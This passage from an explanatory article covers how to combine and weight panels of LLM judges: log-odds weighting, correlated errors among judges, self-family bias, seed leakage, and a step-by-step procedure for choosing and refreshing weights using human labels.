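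With log-odds weights, Li's accuracy rose to 73.9% on JudgeBench and 93.6% on RewardBench, about 3.5 points above equal votes. But log loss on JudgeBench worsened from 0.57 to 1.23. Adding up log odds treats 38 related votes as 38 independent pieces of evidence, which produces extreme probabilities. Keeping only the three judges that did best on the training half gave higher accuracy and lower log loss (0.50).

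Li nevertheless recommends keeping every judge and recalibrating the pooled probabilities, because this gave a log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench. That figure is hard to believe, because each wrong pick has a log loss of at least 0.69. To average 0.016, the pool could be wrong on at most about 2% of the pairs, yet the judges' votes favor the wrong response on a quarter of them. The recalibration may have learned that the correct response always carried the same label in the data.

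Kohli chose the best single judge from the same labels used to score it, which slightly inflates its score. But with 1,000 items per dataset, its leads of 2.5 to 6.5 points over the panel are too large to be mostly luck.

Weighting helps more when the evaluators vary widely in quality. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 models, whose success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, to pick the best of many candidate answers. Learned weights beat a plain average by 7.8 points on average and by up to 11.2, but the weights were fitted to the test labels, so this is an in-sample result. When the weights were fitted to only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average, more than cancelling the typical gain.

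### Weights without labels

An analyst with no labels can still estimate weights from how well the judges agree. Ahn's method assumes that each item has a hidden quality and gives more weight to judges whose ratings track it closely. It also accounts for lenient or harsh judges. Ahn drew 100 random five-judge panels from ten models and measured the rank correlation between the pooled scores and human ratings.

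| Dataset | Items | Plain average | Least-agreeing judge dropped | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Dialogue responses | 360 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The gains are small, but the learned weights beat the plain average in at least 95% of the panels. On the summaries, dropping one judge and averaging the rest equally achieved about three-quarters of the gain.

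Ahn also derives a break-even number of items, above which learned weights beat the average. It is roughly proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the standard deviation of the judges' reliabilities divided by their mean. If judges differ half as much, the analyst needs about four times as many items. In simulations with δ of at least 0.26, 25 items were enough for learned weights to beat the average 93% of the time. The same trade-off explains the forecast combination puzzle, but with an ensemble of models, the analyst can collect the items in an afternoon.

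The weakness is that judges can agree and still be wrong. If most of the judges prefer long answers, a judge who doesn't will look unreliable. Ahn acknowledges that the pooled scores inherit any bias all the judges share.

### What nine judges are worth

If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their average error rate is about as variable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/r, or 2. The effective number of experts is a different measure, because it ignores how similar their errors are.

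In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made the same calculation for several panels on RewardBench, including one that used five open-weight models with two prompts each.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli, MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
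| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

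*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* attributes such overlap to shared training data, similar designs and reused prompts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated grader.

Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Counting every vote as a separate observation can also mislead developers who are comparing two systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that did this found a significant difference, while a test that counted each item once did not.

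Weights can reduce the influence of near-duplicate judges, but the gain may be small. Suppose three judges are equally accurate, but two are closely related and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while the third judge's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of each of the others. The ideal weights are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47, and they reduce the variance of the average error by only about 4% compared with equal weights. Estimating such weights is also risky. Kohli's correlation-based weights helped on RewardBench but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI.

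A panel whose errors are more independent isn't always more accurate, because the independence can come from including weak judges. The mixed panel of 11 had the most independent errors on RewardBench, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

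### When seed scores mislead

Zheng and Zhang drew seeds and targets from the same benchmark, so they didn't test what happens when the task changes. Hossain and colleagues' figures suggest that changing the task matters a lot. GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 92% on RewardBench and the open-weight judges averaged 63%, which would give each frontier judge 4.6 times the log-odds weight of an open-weight one. On the safety dataset, the averages were 71% and 63%, so the ratio would be only 1.7.

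The best judge can also change between similar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.5 points more accurate than Kohli's whole panel on SNLI, but 3.7 points less accurate on MNLI, which uses the same kind of question with different texts.

Random mistakes in the labels are a smaller problem. If 10% of the labels on a two-option task are wrong at random, a judge that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 66%. The order stays the same and the weights move slightly towards equality. Labels written by another model are worse, because a judge then gains weight for sharing that model's mistakes. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some of its labels.

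Seeds may also have leaked into a model's training data. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are public, and Zheng and Zhang did not check for leakage. A model that has memorised the answers to the seeds gets a high weight, and it keeps its apparent advantage on the targets if those have leaked too. Only testing on new or private questions would reveal the problem.

Judges also tend to prefer outputs from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another in 9,312 comparisons. After adjusting for answer quality, all four favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's make-up changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons. Answer order was an even bigger problem for these models, since swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. Seed questions won't reveal family bias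 unless some of the answers come from the judges' own families.

### Choosing, checking and refreshing the weights

Suppose a developer has 400 human labels. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, suggest using a quarter of them to shortlist judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to choose between the resulting panels. They also compared simple weighting methods with a lookup table that holds a separate learned answer for each combination of verdicts. Seven judges that can each answer A, B or tie can produce 2,187 combinations, far too many to learn from 400 labels. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

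The last quarter of the labels can detect only large differences. If two methods disagree on 10 of the 100 items, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, which is as large as most of the gains reported above. The developer therefore needs a sensible default:

1. Take the seeds from the real task, have people label them, and keep them private. Include outputs from every model family that the judges will grade.
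2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and don't let a judge grade its own family if others are available.
3. Drop judges that clearly fail on the seeds, and average the rest equally. This is the default.
4. Compare the default with the best single judge and with mild weights, such as those from average log scores. Switch only if the gain on the last quarter of the labels is at least twice its standard error, or if a single judge does about as well and costs less.
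5. Use separate weights for each subject or type of task only with at least a few dozen seeds for each.
6. If the client needs probabilities, recalibrate the pooled ones on the labels used for fitting.

Hossain and colleagues tested a similar safeguard, using about 100 trusted examples to choose between four voting rules. This method chose plain majority voting on all eight outside datasets. Developers who expect to need a judge for a long time might do better to use their labels to train one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight untrained judges matched human labels less often than one small model trained on human preferences.

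Each weight applies only to the model version and prompt that were scored. When Zhu and colleagues changed the prompts for four judges, about a third of the individual verdicts changed. A developer should rerun the seeds after every change of model or prompt, which takes little work because the labels already exist. Until a new version has been scored, it should get no more than an equal share of the weight. Replacing some of the seeds each time limits the damage if old ones leak.

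Between updates, people should label a small random sample of the panel's recent verdicts, including unanimous ones. Checking only the items on which judges disagree would miss the errors they all share.
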